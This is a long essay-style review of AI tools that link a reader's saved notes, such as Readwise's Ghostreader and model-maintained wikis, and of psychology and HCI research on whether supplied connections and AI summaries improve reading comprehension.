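Since August 2026, Readwise users have been able to ask its assistant, Ghostreader, for links between documents. Ghostreader previously answered questions about one document at a time, but Homsi (2026) announced in *Reader Public Beta Update #14* that it now covers everything a user has saved. One suggested request is to find connections between an idea in the current text and other documents in the library. The answers cite and link to passages, so a reader could check a proposed connection against the original text. Ghostreader can also tag and move documents, and it has ready-made routines such as "Find similar" and "Research a topic".

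Readwise also lets other assistants search the library. If our reader connected it to Claude or ChatGPT, the assistant could run a hybrid search over every document and highlight she had saved, and combine the results with the information it had already stored about her. She could also connect other note apps that allow it.

To ask a tool about earlier notes, a reader has to suspect there is something to find. Rhodes and Starner made the same objection to ordinary search thirty years ago, saying that it can't help people who don't remember enough to ask. Asking also takes effort. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, describes an earlier attempt to use the note app Notion this way. Its agent could search thousands of saved links, but it often left out its sources unless Newton asked again, and using it never became a habit.

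On the other hand, the reader can specify what kind of link she wants, and a capable model can use that to search better. Searching for "notes that contradict this passage" would mostly return notes on the same topic, for the reasons that Sparacino and colleagues found. But the model could first write a sentence that a contradicting note might contain, such as "Newcomers keep quiet when colleagues can hear them", and search for that. If the sentence's embedding were (0, 0.8, 0.6), the same notes and formula as before would now put the contradicting note, the one about quiet starters, first with a score of 0.96, followed by the manager's complaint at 0.64 and the rota at 0.36.

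### Links at the moment of saving

In Andrej Karpathy's "LLM wiki", a collection of pages that a model writes and maintains, the model adds links even earlier, when the user saves a new source. It also revises the existing pages and flags contradictions at that point. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time so he can check the changes and tell the model what to emphasise, but a user can also add many at once with less supervision.

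The model finds pages through an index with one line for each page. Karpathy says this works well without embeddings for up to about a hundred sources, and he suggests hybrid search with re-ranking for larger collections. The user also occasionally asks for a "lint", a check of the whole wiki for contradictions, outdated claims and pages that no other page links to.

This design is well suited to finding contradictions, since the model reads the new source next to what the wiki already says, but the model still has to open the right pages. If the note about quiet starters had ended up on a page about open-plan offices, and the model opened only the pages on recruits and mentoring, it would miss the conflict. One user, commenting under Karpathy's post, has the model check only the pages that a new source affects and their close neighbours, and stops the process when the model finds a serious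 contradiction. The user concedes that a contradiction between two old pages could go unnoticed indefinitely if no new source brought them together.

The wiki can also help with analogies, because it has pages for concepts. If the model had filed the songbird note under "learning by overhearing", it might link the hybrid paper to the same page. This only works if the model chose such a heading when she saved the note, perhaps a year before the paper existed.

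Cochran compared a wiki with ordinary retrieval, using the same 24 papers, 13 questions and model, Claude Opus 4.7, for both. Two other models graded the answers. On the four questions that most required combining papers, the wiki scored 6.6 points higher out of ten for connecting their findings. But most of this advantage disappeared when the retrieval system could split a question into parts and search for each one. The wiki's answers were also nearly twice as long as those of ordinary retrieval, which may have raised its scores, and each took about 21 times as many tokens. A tool that searches several times may therefore find most of the same links for a reader, without anyone having to build a wiki.

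Newton started his own wiki with the entire Platformer archive, from which Claude extracted the people, companies and ideas he had covered since 2020. Each morning he saves a selection of news stories, and a script determines where they belong in the wiki. After just over a month, the wiki had more than 1,440 pages. The Meta page has over 12,000 words and 1,300 links, and Newton admits that it isn't of much practical use day to day.

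Newton has found other pages useful. While new details of a complicated story about AI agents breaking into the company Hugging Face came out every few days for weeks, he reread the wiki's page on it before writing or recording a podcast. A page on AI and Congress gave him an idea for a podcast segment. He used to keep such pages by hand but fell behind as they multiplied. The wiki now maintains them for him, but it needs "more or less constant maintenance" itself because pages grow too long and scripts break. Newton calls it the most useful thing he tried all year but still hesitates to recommend it.

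### Errors that build up

A model that revises its own pages may add a mistake each time, and the next revision starts from the mistaken version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of opposite edits. For instance, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back together. A model that made no mistakes would restore the original document. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, documents edited by the three best models of spring 2026 had lost about a quarter of their content on average. That works out at roughly 1.4% per edit, which someone who checked a single change could easily overlook.

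Newer models have come out since, and most wiki updates change the text less than taking a ledger apart does. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) also offers some reassurance. When strong models only had to pass a text on faithfully, at least 97% of the information tested survived six steps. The paper attributes the losses in other experiments to weak models or to steps that transform the content. But maintaining a wiki consists largely of such steps, because the model condenses sources and merges them into existing pages.

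The changes also follow a pattern. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked stored memories through repeated rewriting and found that, with each round, dates shifted and plans were restated as facts more often. In one case, a woman's plan to set up an academy became a statement that she "is actively building" it.

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) lists the common faults in model-written wikis. Ordinary code can detect some of them, such as a broken link or a missing section. An unsupported fact is harder to detect because a model has to compare the page with its source. Cochran's study did not make that comparison. Human checkers found that the wiki's answers were about as well supported as those from ordinary retrieval, but they checked the wiki's answers against the wiki's own pages, so an answer could pass by repeating a page's error.

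Linking notes to their sources seems to help. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that AI agents could do without stored notes but failed with them. It traced 52% of the failures to a note the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. When each note was linked to the record it came from, so that the agent could check and correct it, the rate of such failures fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Newton checks for himself by opening the original articles before he says anything in public.

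How a tool handles old claims also matters. *Beyond Memory* (2026) contrasts two wiki designs, one that overwrites outdated claims and one that keeps them in place. Our reader may want only the latest figure for office rents, but she would also need a record of her past opinions. Without it, she couldn't find out that the hybrid paper contradicts something she used to believe.

### Whose thinking the notes contain

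Even an accurate wiki page may not record what the user thought, because models tend to change a writer's meaning as well as the wording. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models essays that people had written in 2021 and asked them only to correct the grammar, but the meaning still changed significantly. In a separate experiment with people writing essays, heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

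A wiki requires much heavier rewriting than that. Our reader's note about quiet starters records something she saw, and perhaps her irritation at a fashionable argument for bringing everyone back. The model might merge the note with four articles and write that evidence on open-plan offices is mixed. When she adds the hybrid paper, the tool would link it to that sentence and present the sentence as her earlier thinking. She might believe this, since the sentence is in her own collection and sounds reasonable.

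Newton built his wiki from his own published columns, so it contains more of its owner's thinking than most. But Claude condensed those columns into pages, and Newton found its style so compressed that he had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite much of the result. An opinion from 2021 may therefore have passed through two models before he reads it again. As a safeguard, Karpathy's design doesn't let the model change anything in the folder of original sources. If our reader put her own notes in that folder and had every page link to them, she could open the note about quiet starters and read exactly what she had written.

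## Does being shown a connection help a reader understand?

Suppose our reader is reading the hybrid paper's pages on recruits, and a tool finds the right note, the manager's complaint from last spring, and shows it beside them exactly as she wrote it. Decades of research on prior knowledge suggest that the reminder should help her understand the paper, but research on memory suggests that she would gain more by working out the connection herself.

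### The right knowledge at the right moment

In 1972, the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a short recorded passage about what might go wrong if some balloons popped, a window were shut or a wire broke. The words are all familiar, but almost nobody can tell what is going on. *Some context on context* (Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn, 2020) reprints the passage, so readers can try it themselves. Some listeners first saw a drawing of a man in the street serenading a woman at a high window, with balloons holding his loudspeaker up beside her.

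Those listeners recalled 8.0 of the passage's 14 ideas on average, according to Nailib's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension Bransford & Johnson's Study*, a revision guide for students. People who heard the passage once without the drawing recalled 3.6, as did people who saw the drawing only afterwards. People who first saw the same objects in an arrangement that didn't show how they worked together recalled 4.0. If links work similarly, our reader would gain most from one that appears before or during her reading and shows her how the paper's ideas fit together. A link to her office rota, which shares the paper's subject but explains nothing in it, would be more like the rearranged drawing.

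The drawing gave listeners information they could hardly have guessed. A second experiment only reminded people of something they already knew, which is closer to what a linking tool does. The passage described washing clothes, but in such general terms that it could have been about almost any chore. According to InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, 18 of the 52 listeners read in advance that the paragraph would be about washing clothes, 17 learned this after hearing it, and 17 never learned it. The 18 who knew in advance remembered about twice as much as either other group. Bransford and Johnson concluded that knowledge helps only when something has brought it to mind.

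Both passages were obscure on purpose. A research paper normally announces its subject in the title, so a reminder has less to add.

Still, people often fail to use what they know, even when they learned it minutes earlier. Bransford and two colleagues showed this in 1983 with riddles. One asked how a psychic could tell the score of any baseball game before it started. People had already read a list of statements that included the answer, that the score before any game is nil–nil. Those who learned that the statements were relevant solved many more riddles than those who didn't. Adams, Kasserman and colleagues (1988), in *Memory access*, argue that people failed because they didn't spontaneously think of the statements. Bransford came to call this the problem of "inert knowledge".

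This is probably the best argument for linking tools. Our reader may remember the manager's complaint if someone asks her about it, but not think of it while she reads the hybrid paper. The tool would do what the experimenters did when they told people that the earlier statements mattered.

Adams and colleagues also found that people who first met the statements as small problems to solve used them more often without a hint. Reading Hall of Fame's *The Adventures of John Bransford* likewise reports that people are less likely to use information they learned as plain facts. Our reader might therefore need fewer reminders if she wrote her notes as puzzles, such as "Why would recruits at home stop asking questions?"

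### What the baseball study found

The best-known evidence on prior knowledge comes from Recht and Leslie's *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988). They gave 624 pupils at a Wisconsin middle school a test of baseball knowledge and chose 64 of them for four groups of 16. The pupils silently read a 625-word account of half an inning, divided into five parts. After each part, they acted out the play with wooden figures on a model field and retold it in their own words. Recht and Leslie counted how many of the text's 197 statements each pupil retold.

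| Average statements retold | Knew a lot about baseball | Knew little about baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

The poor readers who knew baseball retold far more than the good readers who didn't. They also included about twice as many statements in a summary at the end (30.4 against 14.5). Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge of a subject can make up for weak reading.

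Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn reject that conclusion. They argue that Recht and Leslie's study, which found no significant difference between good and poor readers, could easily have missed one because its groups were small and it left out pupils with very weak vocabularies. Good readers retold on average 18 to 20 more statements than poor readers at both levels of baseball knowledge, which supports this criticism. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn accept that knowing about baseball made a very large difference, but say anyone could have predicted that.

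The more important limitation for linking tools is that nobody reminded these pupils of anything. The groups differed in what they had learned over years of watching and playing baseball, which is more than a single note can supply. Our reader already knows a great deal about remote work, so she resembles the pupils who knew baseball and would bring much of the relevant knowledge to the paper without help.

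Prior knowledge can also mislead. In *Learning New Information from Text*, a 1982 study, children who held a mistaken belief about a subject tended to rely on it even when the text contradicted it. A tool that showed our reader an old, mistaken note might strengthen the mistake just as she was reading the correction.

A reminder also affects which details a reader notices. *Time Course of Schema Effects* reports two experiments in which people read and recalled a story from an assigned point of view. In studies of this kind, people who read about a house as a burglar remember the valuables, while those who read as a buyer remember the leaking roof. The viewpoint affected recall whether people adopted it before reading, shortly afterwards or much later. So a late link may still help our reader recall parts of a text she has understood, even though a late drawing didn't help people make sense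 of the balloon passage. But if the manager's complaint leads her to read the paper as being about recruits, she may take in less of what it reports about office rents.

### Connections that readers make for themselves

People generally remember something better if they produced it than if they only read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. In a 1978 experiment, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave some people pairs of related words to read, such as *rapid* and *fast*. Others saw only *rapid* and the letter *f*, and had to supply a word with the same meaning. On later tests, the people who had supplied the words remembered them better than those who had read them.

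Elaborative interrogation, which means asking oneself why a statement is true, applies the same principle to sentences. In 1987, Michael Pressley and colleagues gave students sentences such as "The hungry man got into the car." One group had to explain why that particular man would do that. Another group read a ready-made explanation, for example that the man was going to a restaurant, and a third read only the sentence. When asked later which man had done what, students who had come up with their own explanations were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 37% in each of the other groups. Reading a supplied explanation did not improve students' recall.

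That result raises a concern about a tool that writes, "This relates to your note because recruits need experienced colleagues nearby," because our reader would get the explanation without having to think of it. But Pressley's sentences were unrelated to each other, and the test measured memory for who did what, which is very different from understanding a forty-page paper.

Research on self-explanation comes closer, because it uses longer texts. In self-explanation, readers explain each new piece of information to themselves as they read, including how it fits with what they already know. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues had eighth-grade students read about blood circulation. Students who explained every sentence scored 32 percentage points higher on a test after reading than on one before, while students who read the text twice scored 22 points higher. In *Strengthening the Student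 Toolbox*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, the psychologist John Dunlosky says self-explanation may be most useful for understanding what one reads. Dunlosky and colleagues reviewed ten study techniques and rated both self-explanation and elaborative interrogation as moderately useful, behind practice tests and spreading study over time, partly because few researchers had tried them in real classrooms.

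Whether a supplied connection does harm may depend on how much the reader knows. In 1996, Danielle McNamara, Walter Kintsch and colleagues gave students different versions of a text about heart disease, some of which spelled out how each statement followed from the last. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the connections spelled out. Those who knew more did better on inference questions after reading a text with gaps, presumably because they had to fill the gaps themselves. A later study found this advantage only among knowledgeable students with weaker reading skills, while skilled readers did well with the fuller text. Our reader is both knowledgeable and practised, so it's unclear from this research whether she should avoid explained links.

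Some designers regard the reader's effort as something to reduce. H-MAPS shows questions beside the papers it suggests, and Nishikawa and Kato see this as a benefit because users no longer have to infer why a paper might be useful and only have to check whether the question matches what they want. This makes a bad suggestion quicker to dismiss. But when a suggestion is good, making the inference themselves might have helped readers understand.

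Working alone also has drawbacks. In a later experiment with riddles, people who first came up with their own answers then recalled fewer of the earlier statements than people who read those same answers, probably because the second group noticed more often that the statements were relevant. If our reader has already decided that recruits ask more questions on Tuesdays because meetings happen then, she may not look for another explanation in her notes.

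A linking tool can find her note and can also explain how it bears on the paper. The riddle experiments support letting the tool find the note, since people often don't think of relevant things they know. The experiments on explanation are a reason to leave at least some of the explaining to her. For example, the tool could show the manager's complaint beside the relevant paragraph without explaining the connection.

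### Links inside a research paper

In *Surfacing Structure in Documents through AI-Generated Cross-Modal Links*, Hwang, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2026) tested AI-made links with people who were reading for understanding. The links connect parts of a single paper. Models pick out the important elements of each figure, mark them with purple dots, and highlight phrases in the text that refer to them. Clicking a dot opens a panel with a copy of the figure, a short model-written explanation, and related passages from elsewhere in the paper.

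The trial involved 18 engineering students at the University of Pennsylvania. Nine read a paper with the links, and the other nine read it without them. They had 25 minutes to read it and answer ten short questions, and could look at the paper throughout. Two markers gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Students with the links gave more fully correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the students took or how hard they found the task, but the groups were too small to rule one out.

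The links helped most clearly when an answer required details two or four paragraphs apart. They made no significant difference when the details were all in a figure and its caption, which makes sense if the links mainly save readers from searching. They also brought no general improvement on a question that required a detail 62 paragraphs from the figure where students usually started. Only one of the 18 students got full marks from both markers on that question, after finding the answer in an explanation the model wrote.

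The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The four-paragraph result comes from a single question, and the improvement at three paragraphs was no longer significant after Hwang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The overall result is also less certain because the main test treats 175 answers from only 18 people as independent.

It is also unclear how much of the gain was in understanding. Hwang and colleagues turned off the browser's search function for both groups because it would have served some of the same purpose as the links. Six of the nine students without links said they had trouble finding the right information, and five described a lot of scrolling. The links may therefore have helped mainly by getting students to the right paragraph before time ran out. Some questions did ask for an explanation, such as why one part of a process forms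 a loop, but students had the paper open and could answer without relying on memory.

A tool like this could show our reader the connection between a chart of office attendance on page six of the hybrid paper and the limitation on page nineteen. It would show every other reader the same connection, because it doesn't use her notes.

### Medical summaries fitted to the reader

A tool can also adapt a text to an individual reader. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with summaries of medical research. Fifty American adults without medical training each worked through six research abstracts. For three abstracts, they read a plain-language summary by experts from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For the other three, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions. A model then wrote a summary based on the abstract and the conversation.

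Participants answered comprehension questions immediately after each summary. They averaged 9.03 out of 12 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a gain of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same.

Personalisation may not explain the gain. The new summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words against 398, and readers had discussed the subject with the chatbot before seeing them. Asking questions can help people make connections for themselves, so the conversation could have helped even if everyone had then read the same summary. However, the number of questions a person asked didn't predict their gain. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could also have raised scores, although they didn't rise steadily within either half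 of the study. Also, 83 people started the evaluation, but the final sample included only the 50 who were willing to finish all six summaries.

Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, especially on how well the summaries explained unfamiliar ideas. But these ratings had almost no correlation with how much participants understood. How helpful a linking tool feels would therefore be a poor way for our reader to judge whether it improves their understanding.

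Chan and colleagues also looked at the conversations of the five people whose scores fell by more than one point. In one, the abstract reported that nursery programmes had little or no effect on children's diet or exercise. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers that implied they worked. Another participant asked only what medical terms meant and missed questions about the results. In a third conversation, the chatbot stressed that a cough treatment was recommended for children over two. The participant gave that age group when asked about safety concerns, which applied to children under two. These five had scored unusually high with the expert summaries, so some of the decline may have been chance, but the examples show how accurate background can distract a reader from what a study found.

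A separate test of five models measured other drawbacks. Each model wrote summaries with and without information about the reader, and GPT-5.2 graded them. The results for GPT-5.2's own summaries were as follows.

| Information about the reader | Requested explanations included | Added explanations backed by medical sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 64% |
| Survey answers | 55% | 51% |
| One similar abstract from the reader's history, with what they had wanted to know | 51% | 53% |

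The personalised summaries covered more of what readers had asked for, but more of their added explanations lacked support. The grader checked each explanation against only five extracts from medical papers, so an unsupported one may still be correct. Personalisation also sometimes led models to introduce or reinforce biased statements about social groups. This never happened with GPT-5.2. It happened most often with Qwen3-4B, a small model, in 6.5% of its summaries when it received the reader's details as a first-person life story.

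The bottom row of the table is closest to our reader's situation, because the model drew on something the same person had read before. But only a grading model assessed those summaries, and no participant read them. The model also had far less reading history to draw on than two years of notes would provide.

### Links to a reader's own notes

None of these experiments linked a new text to people's own earlier notes and then, days or weeks later, tested what they had understood. Nishikawa and Kato did not run such a test with H-MAPS, nor did Rhodes and Maes with their programs that suggest a user's own documents.

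Related studies make it plausible that being shown a connection sometimes helps. If our reader has forgotten the manager's complaint, or doesn't realise that it matters, a reminder should make her more likely to see why the trial in the hybrid paper turned out as it did. The benefit should be smaller if she would have thought of the complaint anyway, and a link to something that only shares the paper's topic could distract her. We know much less about whether she would still understand the paper better a month later. Hwang and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both tested people on texts they had just read or still had open, and neither study used a delayed test.

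A trial could test this with people who already keep notes. Each would read several new papers. Some papers would come with no note, some with one of the reader's old notes beside the relevant passage, and some with a note and a model's explanation of how it connects to the passage. For the rest, readers would see a note and have to explain the connection themselves. Two weeks later, they would answer questions about what each paper claimed, why its results came out as they did and where those results might not apply. If the research on explanations that learners generate themselves carries over to this kind of reading, people should do best on the papers where they explained the connection themselves.

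The trial would also need to include some poor links, because real tools produce them. The reader might convince herself that a note about Tuesday meetings is relevant to a paper about Tuesday attendance. She would then remember the false connection better because she had worked out the explanation herself.

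## What does a reader learn from a summary compared with the full text?

Our reader could ask for a ten-line summary of the hybrid paper instead of reading its forty pages. Surprisingly, some of the best-known early experiments comparing the two approaches found that people learned more from a summary than from the full text.

### Textbook chapters and their summaries

In *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, the psychologists Lynne Reder and John Anderson (1980) start by noting that a typical college textbook has about 400 pages and 150,000 words, and that no teacher believes students will memorise all of it. If students will remember only the main points, they may not need most of the other words.

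Reder and Anderson prepared summaries of the main points of textbook chapters from a range of fields, each about a fifth as long as the chapter. Students who studied a summary consistently did better on questions about the main points than students who studied the full chapter, whether they were tested 20 minutes, a week, or 6 to 12 months later.

The summaries kept their advantage even when Reder and Anderson underlined the main points in the full text, so the advantage probably didn't arise because students with a whole chapter couldn't tell which points mattered. In follow-up experiments published in 1982, they found two better explanations. Details drew attention away from the main points, and students remembered a main point better if they met it again after a gap. A reader can go through a short text several times in the hour it takes to read a chapter once.

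Details in a textbook can get in the way of learning, even though examples and background give a reader more to connect a point to. This is perhaps because the author has made the connections, not the reader. Ready-made explanations also didn't improve recall in Michael Pressley's experiment, which used sentences such as one about a hungry man.

These experiments tested only the main points, which the summaries contained, so students who read full chapters got no credit for anything else they had learned. The summaries were also long by today's standards. At the same proportion, a summary of the hybrid paper would be eight pages long, whereas a ten-line summary is less than one per cent of the paper's length.

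### AI answers and web pages

A summary now often replaces a whole search. Someone who asks a chatbot how to plant a vegetable garden gets a single answer that combines many sources, while a search engine returns a list of pages to open and compare. Melumad and Yun (2025) argue in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search* that people learn a lot from finding and comparing the pages. For example, one page might advise planting after the last frost, and another might recommend starting in February. A reader who wonders how both can be right may work out that the second page is about seedlings on a windowsill. A chatbot would probably just list the two steps in order.

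Melumad and Yun tested the idea in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some researched the subject with Google and others with ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote their advice.

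To rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had given people less information, Melumad and Yun let another 1,979 people type a single query and then showed everyone the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In a third experiment, everyone used Google to research how to live more healthily, but some used its ordinary search results and others used AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. Because everyone used the same platform, people's opinions of ChatGPT and Google couldn't explain the result.

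People who learned from summaries spent less time on their research and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into writing their advice, and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person. Melumad and Yun asked 1,501 other people, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, to rate pieces of advice. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found the advice from summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

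None of these measures directly tests what people knew. Someone who has read a good summary may know plenty about tomatoes but see little point in writing it down for a hypothetical friend. Hedrih notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, although the results also held for subjects that mattered to them personally. The consistent results are good evidence that the difference is real, but not that it is large, because with samples in the thousands even a small difference can be statistically significant.

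The experiment with identical facts is the most interesting one for our reader, because it suggests that she could learn less from a summary even if it left out nothing important. The experiment doesn't fully explain why. People who worked from web pages also spent longer on the subject, and the extra time may have helped them as much as comparing sources did.

Many chatbots now link to their sources, so people can do some of the comparing themselves. Melumad and Yun tested a version of ChatGPT that provided links with roughly 800 people, and the learning was still shallower than with a web search. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that only about one in four people opened any links. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer told the magazine that following the links or checking the facts would give people some of the benefits of a web search.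 That seems likely, but it is hard to tell from this experiment, because the people who opened links chose to and may have been more curious from the start.

Melumad doesn't think people should give up chatbots. In an essay on the research, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), she treats a summary as good enough for a quick factual answer but not for building deep knowledge of a subject.

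### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) tested knowledge more directly. Participants spent eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. The Google group added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI Overview. Each morning, participants received a new topic, such as how to eat healthily while travelling, and spent at least ten minutes on it. Later in the day, they wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information.

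Participants took a knowledge test before and after the eight days. Some questions only required them to remember and understand ideas from the subject, while others required them to apply the ideas or make a judgement, for example about the nutritional quality of two meal plans. Finally, they wrote a three-day meal plan of their own. Mittal and colleagues had first tried out the test on 11 people and dropped questions most of them could answer without studying. They also made sure nobody could find an answer just by reading the first sentence of a ChatGPT reply or the titles in a list of search results.

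On average, the ChatGPT group learned less. The difference was clearest on the questions that required people to apply ideas or make a judgement.

Mittal and colleagues found likely reasons in the diaries. People let ChatGPT choose the information for them, and it tended to offer finished solutions more than the principles behind them. Someone given a complete meal plan can follow it without learning how to tell a good plan from a bad one. The chat format also seemed to narrow people's questions, so they explored less of the subject. Participants felt less in control of their search and had to put mental effort into managing that, so they didn't necessarily find the process relaxing.

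This is better evidence about knowledge than the advice to an imaginary friend, because the questions had right and wrong answers or a fixed marking scheme. But the experiment covers only one subject, and everyone spent at least 20 minutes a day writing about their searches. Few people normally do this, and it may have helped them learn. The experiment also compares two whole ways of doing research. The ChatGPT users could ask whatever they liked, so some of the difference may come from their questions rather than from reading summaries.

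### Short histories by ChatGPT and by people

Two experiments on history seem to suggest the opposite. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when around 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. Some read a post by experts at the University of Washington and others read an account by ChatGPT, each about 500 words long. Immediately afterwards, those who had read ChatGPT's account answered more factual questions correctly.

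The second experiment involved about 1,900 people who resembled the American population in age, education, income and several other ways. They read about the strike and about student protests in 1968 that led many universities to set up ethnic studies departments. This time the human texts were Wikipedia articles, which Karell and colleagues edited to match the length of ChatGPT's.

In both experiments, people who read ChatGPT's text scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than those who read the human-written one. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average ChatGPT reader did better than about 68% of the other group. The advantage didn't depend on whether people knew that an AI had written the text. It also appeared among men and women, at every level of income and education, and among people with strong digital skills and those with weak ones. The result was unclear only for the 115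 Black participants.

Karell and colleagues also had ChatGPT write a conservative and a liberal version of each history. People who read these slanted versions still remembered more facts than those who read Wikipedia. A reader can therefore do well on a factual test without reading a balanced account.

But everyone in these experiments read something short, so the results don't show what readers lose when they read a summary instead of the full text. They do suggest that ChatGPT's style makes facts easier to take in. Its sentences tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's, and its texts scored better on two standard measures of readability. Karell and colleagues point out that developers train these models to produce text that people like to read. But they used too few texts to be sure that the style explains the result, and they suspect it could become dull over a long conversation.

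ChatGPT had an advantage in the first experiment because the researchers included the test questions and answers in its instructions, to make sure that both texts contained the necessary facts. In the second experiment, they took the questions from facts that appeared in every version, and the difference was just as large. But ChatGPT drafted those questions too, and it might have picked facts that its own texts expressed especially clearly.

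### When the reader is already skilled

Etkin and colleagues (2025) found that people who already had strong comprehension skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. They suggest that this may be because AI summaries often leave out details that a reader needs for a good understanding. This account of their study comes from *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how AI affects people.

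Skilled readers plausibly lose the most when a summary omits details, because they would have noticed those details in the original and worked out what they meant, while other readers might have missed them anyway. This loss can occur even when every sentence in the summary is correct, and errors would do further damage.

Making a text easier is different from making it shorter, because an easier version can keep every point of the original in plainer words. Al-Refai and colleagues also cite work by Çelik and colleagues (2024), in which students understood material better and drew more inferences from it when ChatGPT simplified it. If the hybrid paper is badly written, our reader might do better with a plain version of its pages on recruits than with a summary of the whole paper.

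### A summary alongside the text

A reader can also read both the summary and the full text. *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, a master's thesis by Profeti and Pinzauti at the Politecnico di Milano, describes an experiment in which 36 people read short articles. Some also saw AI summaries before, during or after reading an article.

Readers who had summaries did better on multiple-choice questions, where they only had to recognise the right answer, but no better when they had to write down what they remembered without prompts. The summaries helped most when people saw them before reading. Similarly, the drawing for Bransford and Johnson's balloon passage helped only when people saw it before the passage.

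Presenting a summary as bullet points instead of a paragraph seemed to make people more likely to choose false answers that the researchers had planted in the test, with an odds ratio of 5.93. For example, if one in ten paragraph readers had chosen a planted answer, about four in ten bullet-point readers would have done so. Profeti and Pinzauti think that people who read separate fragments find it harder to keep track of where information came from.

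An experiment with 36 people can't support such a precise number, especially since some of them saw no summaries. A few careless readers in one group could have changed the result a lot. The advantage of seeing a summary first is more believable because it fits older research, but the finding about bullet points needs to be tested in a much larger experiment before anyone changes how they format summaries.

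### Why the results differ

The main experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because they compared different things and tested different kinds of learning.

| Experiments | What they compared | What people had to do | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reder and Anderson | Summaries and textbook chapters | Answer questions about the main points | Summary readers |
| Melumad and Yun | AI summaries and web pages | Write advice and report how much they had learned | People who used web pages |
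| Mittal and colleagues | ChatGPT and Google | Recall facts, make judgements and plan meals | Google users |
| Karell and colleagues | Short texts by ChatGPT and by people | Answer factual questions | ChatGPT's readers |
| Etkin and colleagues | AI summaries and original texts | Show that they understood the text | Skilled readers with the original |

Some simple arithmetic shows how much can depend on the test. Suppose that people who study a summary remember 80% of the points in it and, naturally, nothing that it leaves out. People who study the full text remember only 60% of those points, because they have more to take in, but they also remember 30% of the details. If *p* is the share of test questions about points in the summary, and the remaining questions are about details, the average scores are:

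Summary: 0.8*p*

Full text: 0.6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)

Suppose people who read a summary correctly answer 80% of questions about main points and none about details, while people who read the full text answer 60% and 30%. The summary group scores higher on a test of main points alone, but if half the questions are about details, the full-text group scores higher, by 45% to 40%. The groups tie when 60% of the questions are about main points. These percentages are invented, but with any similar numbers, which group scores higher could depend on the mix of questions. Reder and Anderson asked only about main points, the mix that most favors a summary.

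When Melumad and Yun gave everyone the same facts, people still learned less from summaries, so missing details can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that people who saw a summary spent less time and thought on the subject, while those who saw several websites had to fit the information together themselves. Doing so may have helped them build a better situation model, which they would need to advise a friend whose garden was small or shady. Answering a factual question about the Seattle strike requires only a textbase, so a clear short text is enough.

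Study time also matters, because a short text helps students who use the time it saves to review the main points. People who ask a chatbot about vegetable gardens usually stop once they have an answer. Melumad and Yun let participants stop at that point, so their results show what people tend to learn from summaries, not what they could learn if they studied for as long as the people with web pages. The summary readers may have learned more per minute. Learning three quarters as much in a third of the time would be worthwhile for many purposes.

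The experiments also differ in how long the researchers waited before testing people. Reder and Anderson found that the advantage of summaries lasted for months, but those were human-made summaries of textbook chapters. Karell and colleagues tested people immediately, and Melumad and Yun had participants write advice straight after doing their research. In the experiment by Mittal and colleagues, some of the material was about a week old by the final test. In a trial in English schools, researchers tested pupils after three days, but those pupils had read the text themselves and had a chatbot to help them with it.

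Testing readers after a longer delay might change the results for AI summaries in either direction. Readers' understanding of a subject (the situation model) lasts longer than their memory of what a text said (the textbase), so people who understood the subject better from web pages might be further ahead a month later. But most people forget details quickly, and after a year someone who read a full paper may remember little more than its main points, which a summary would have taught just as well. Karell and colleagues recommend that future experiments measure more than immediate recall of facts.

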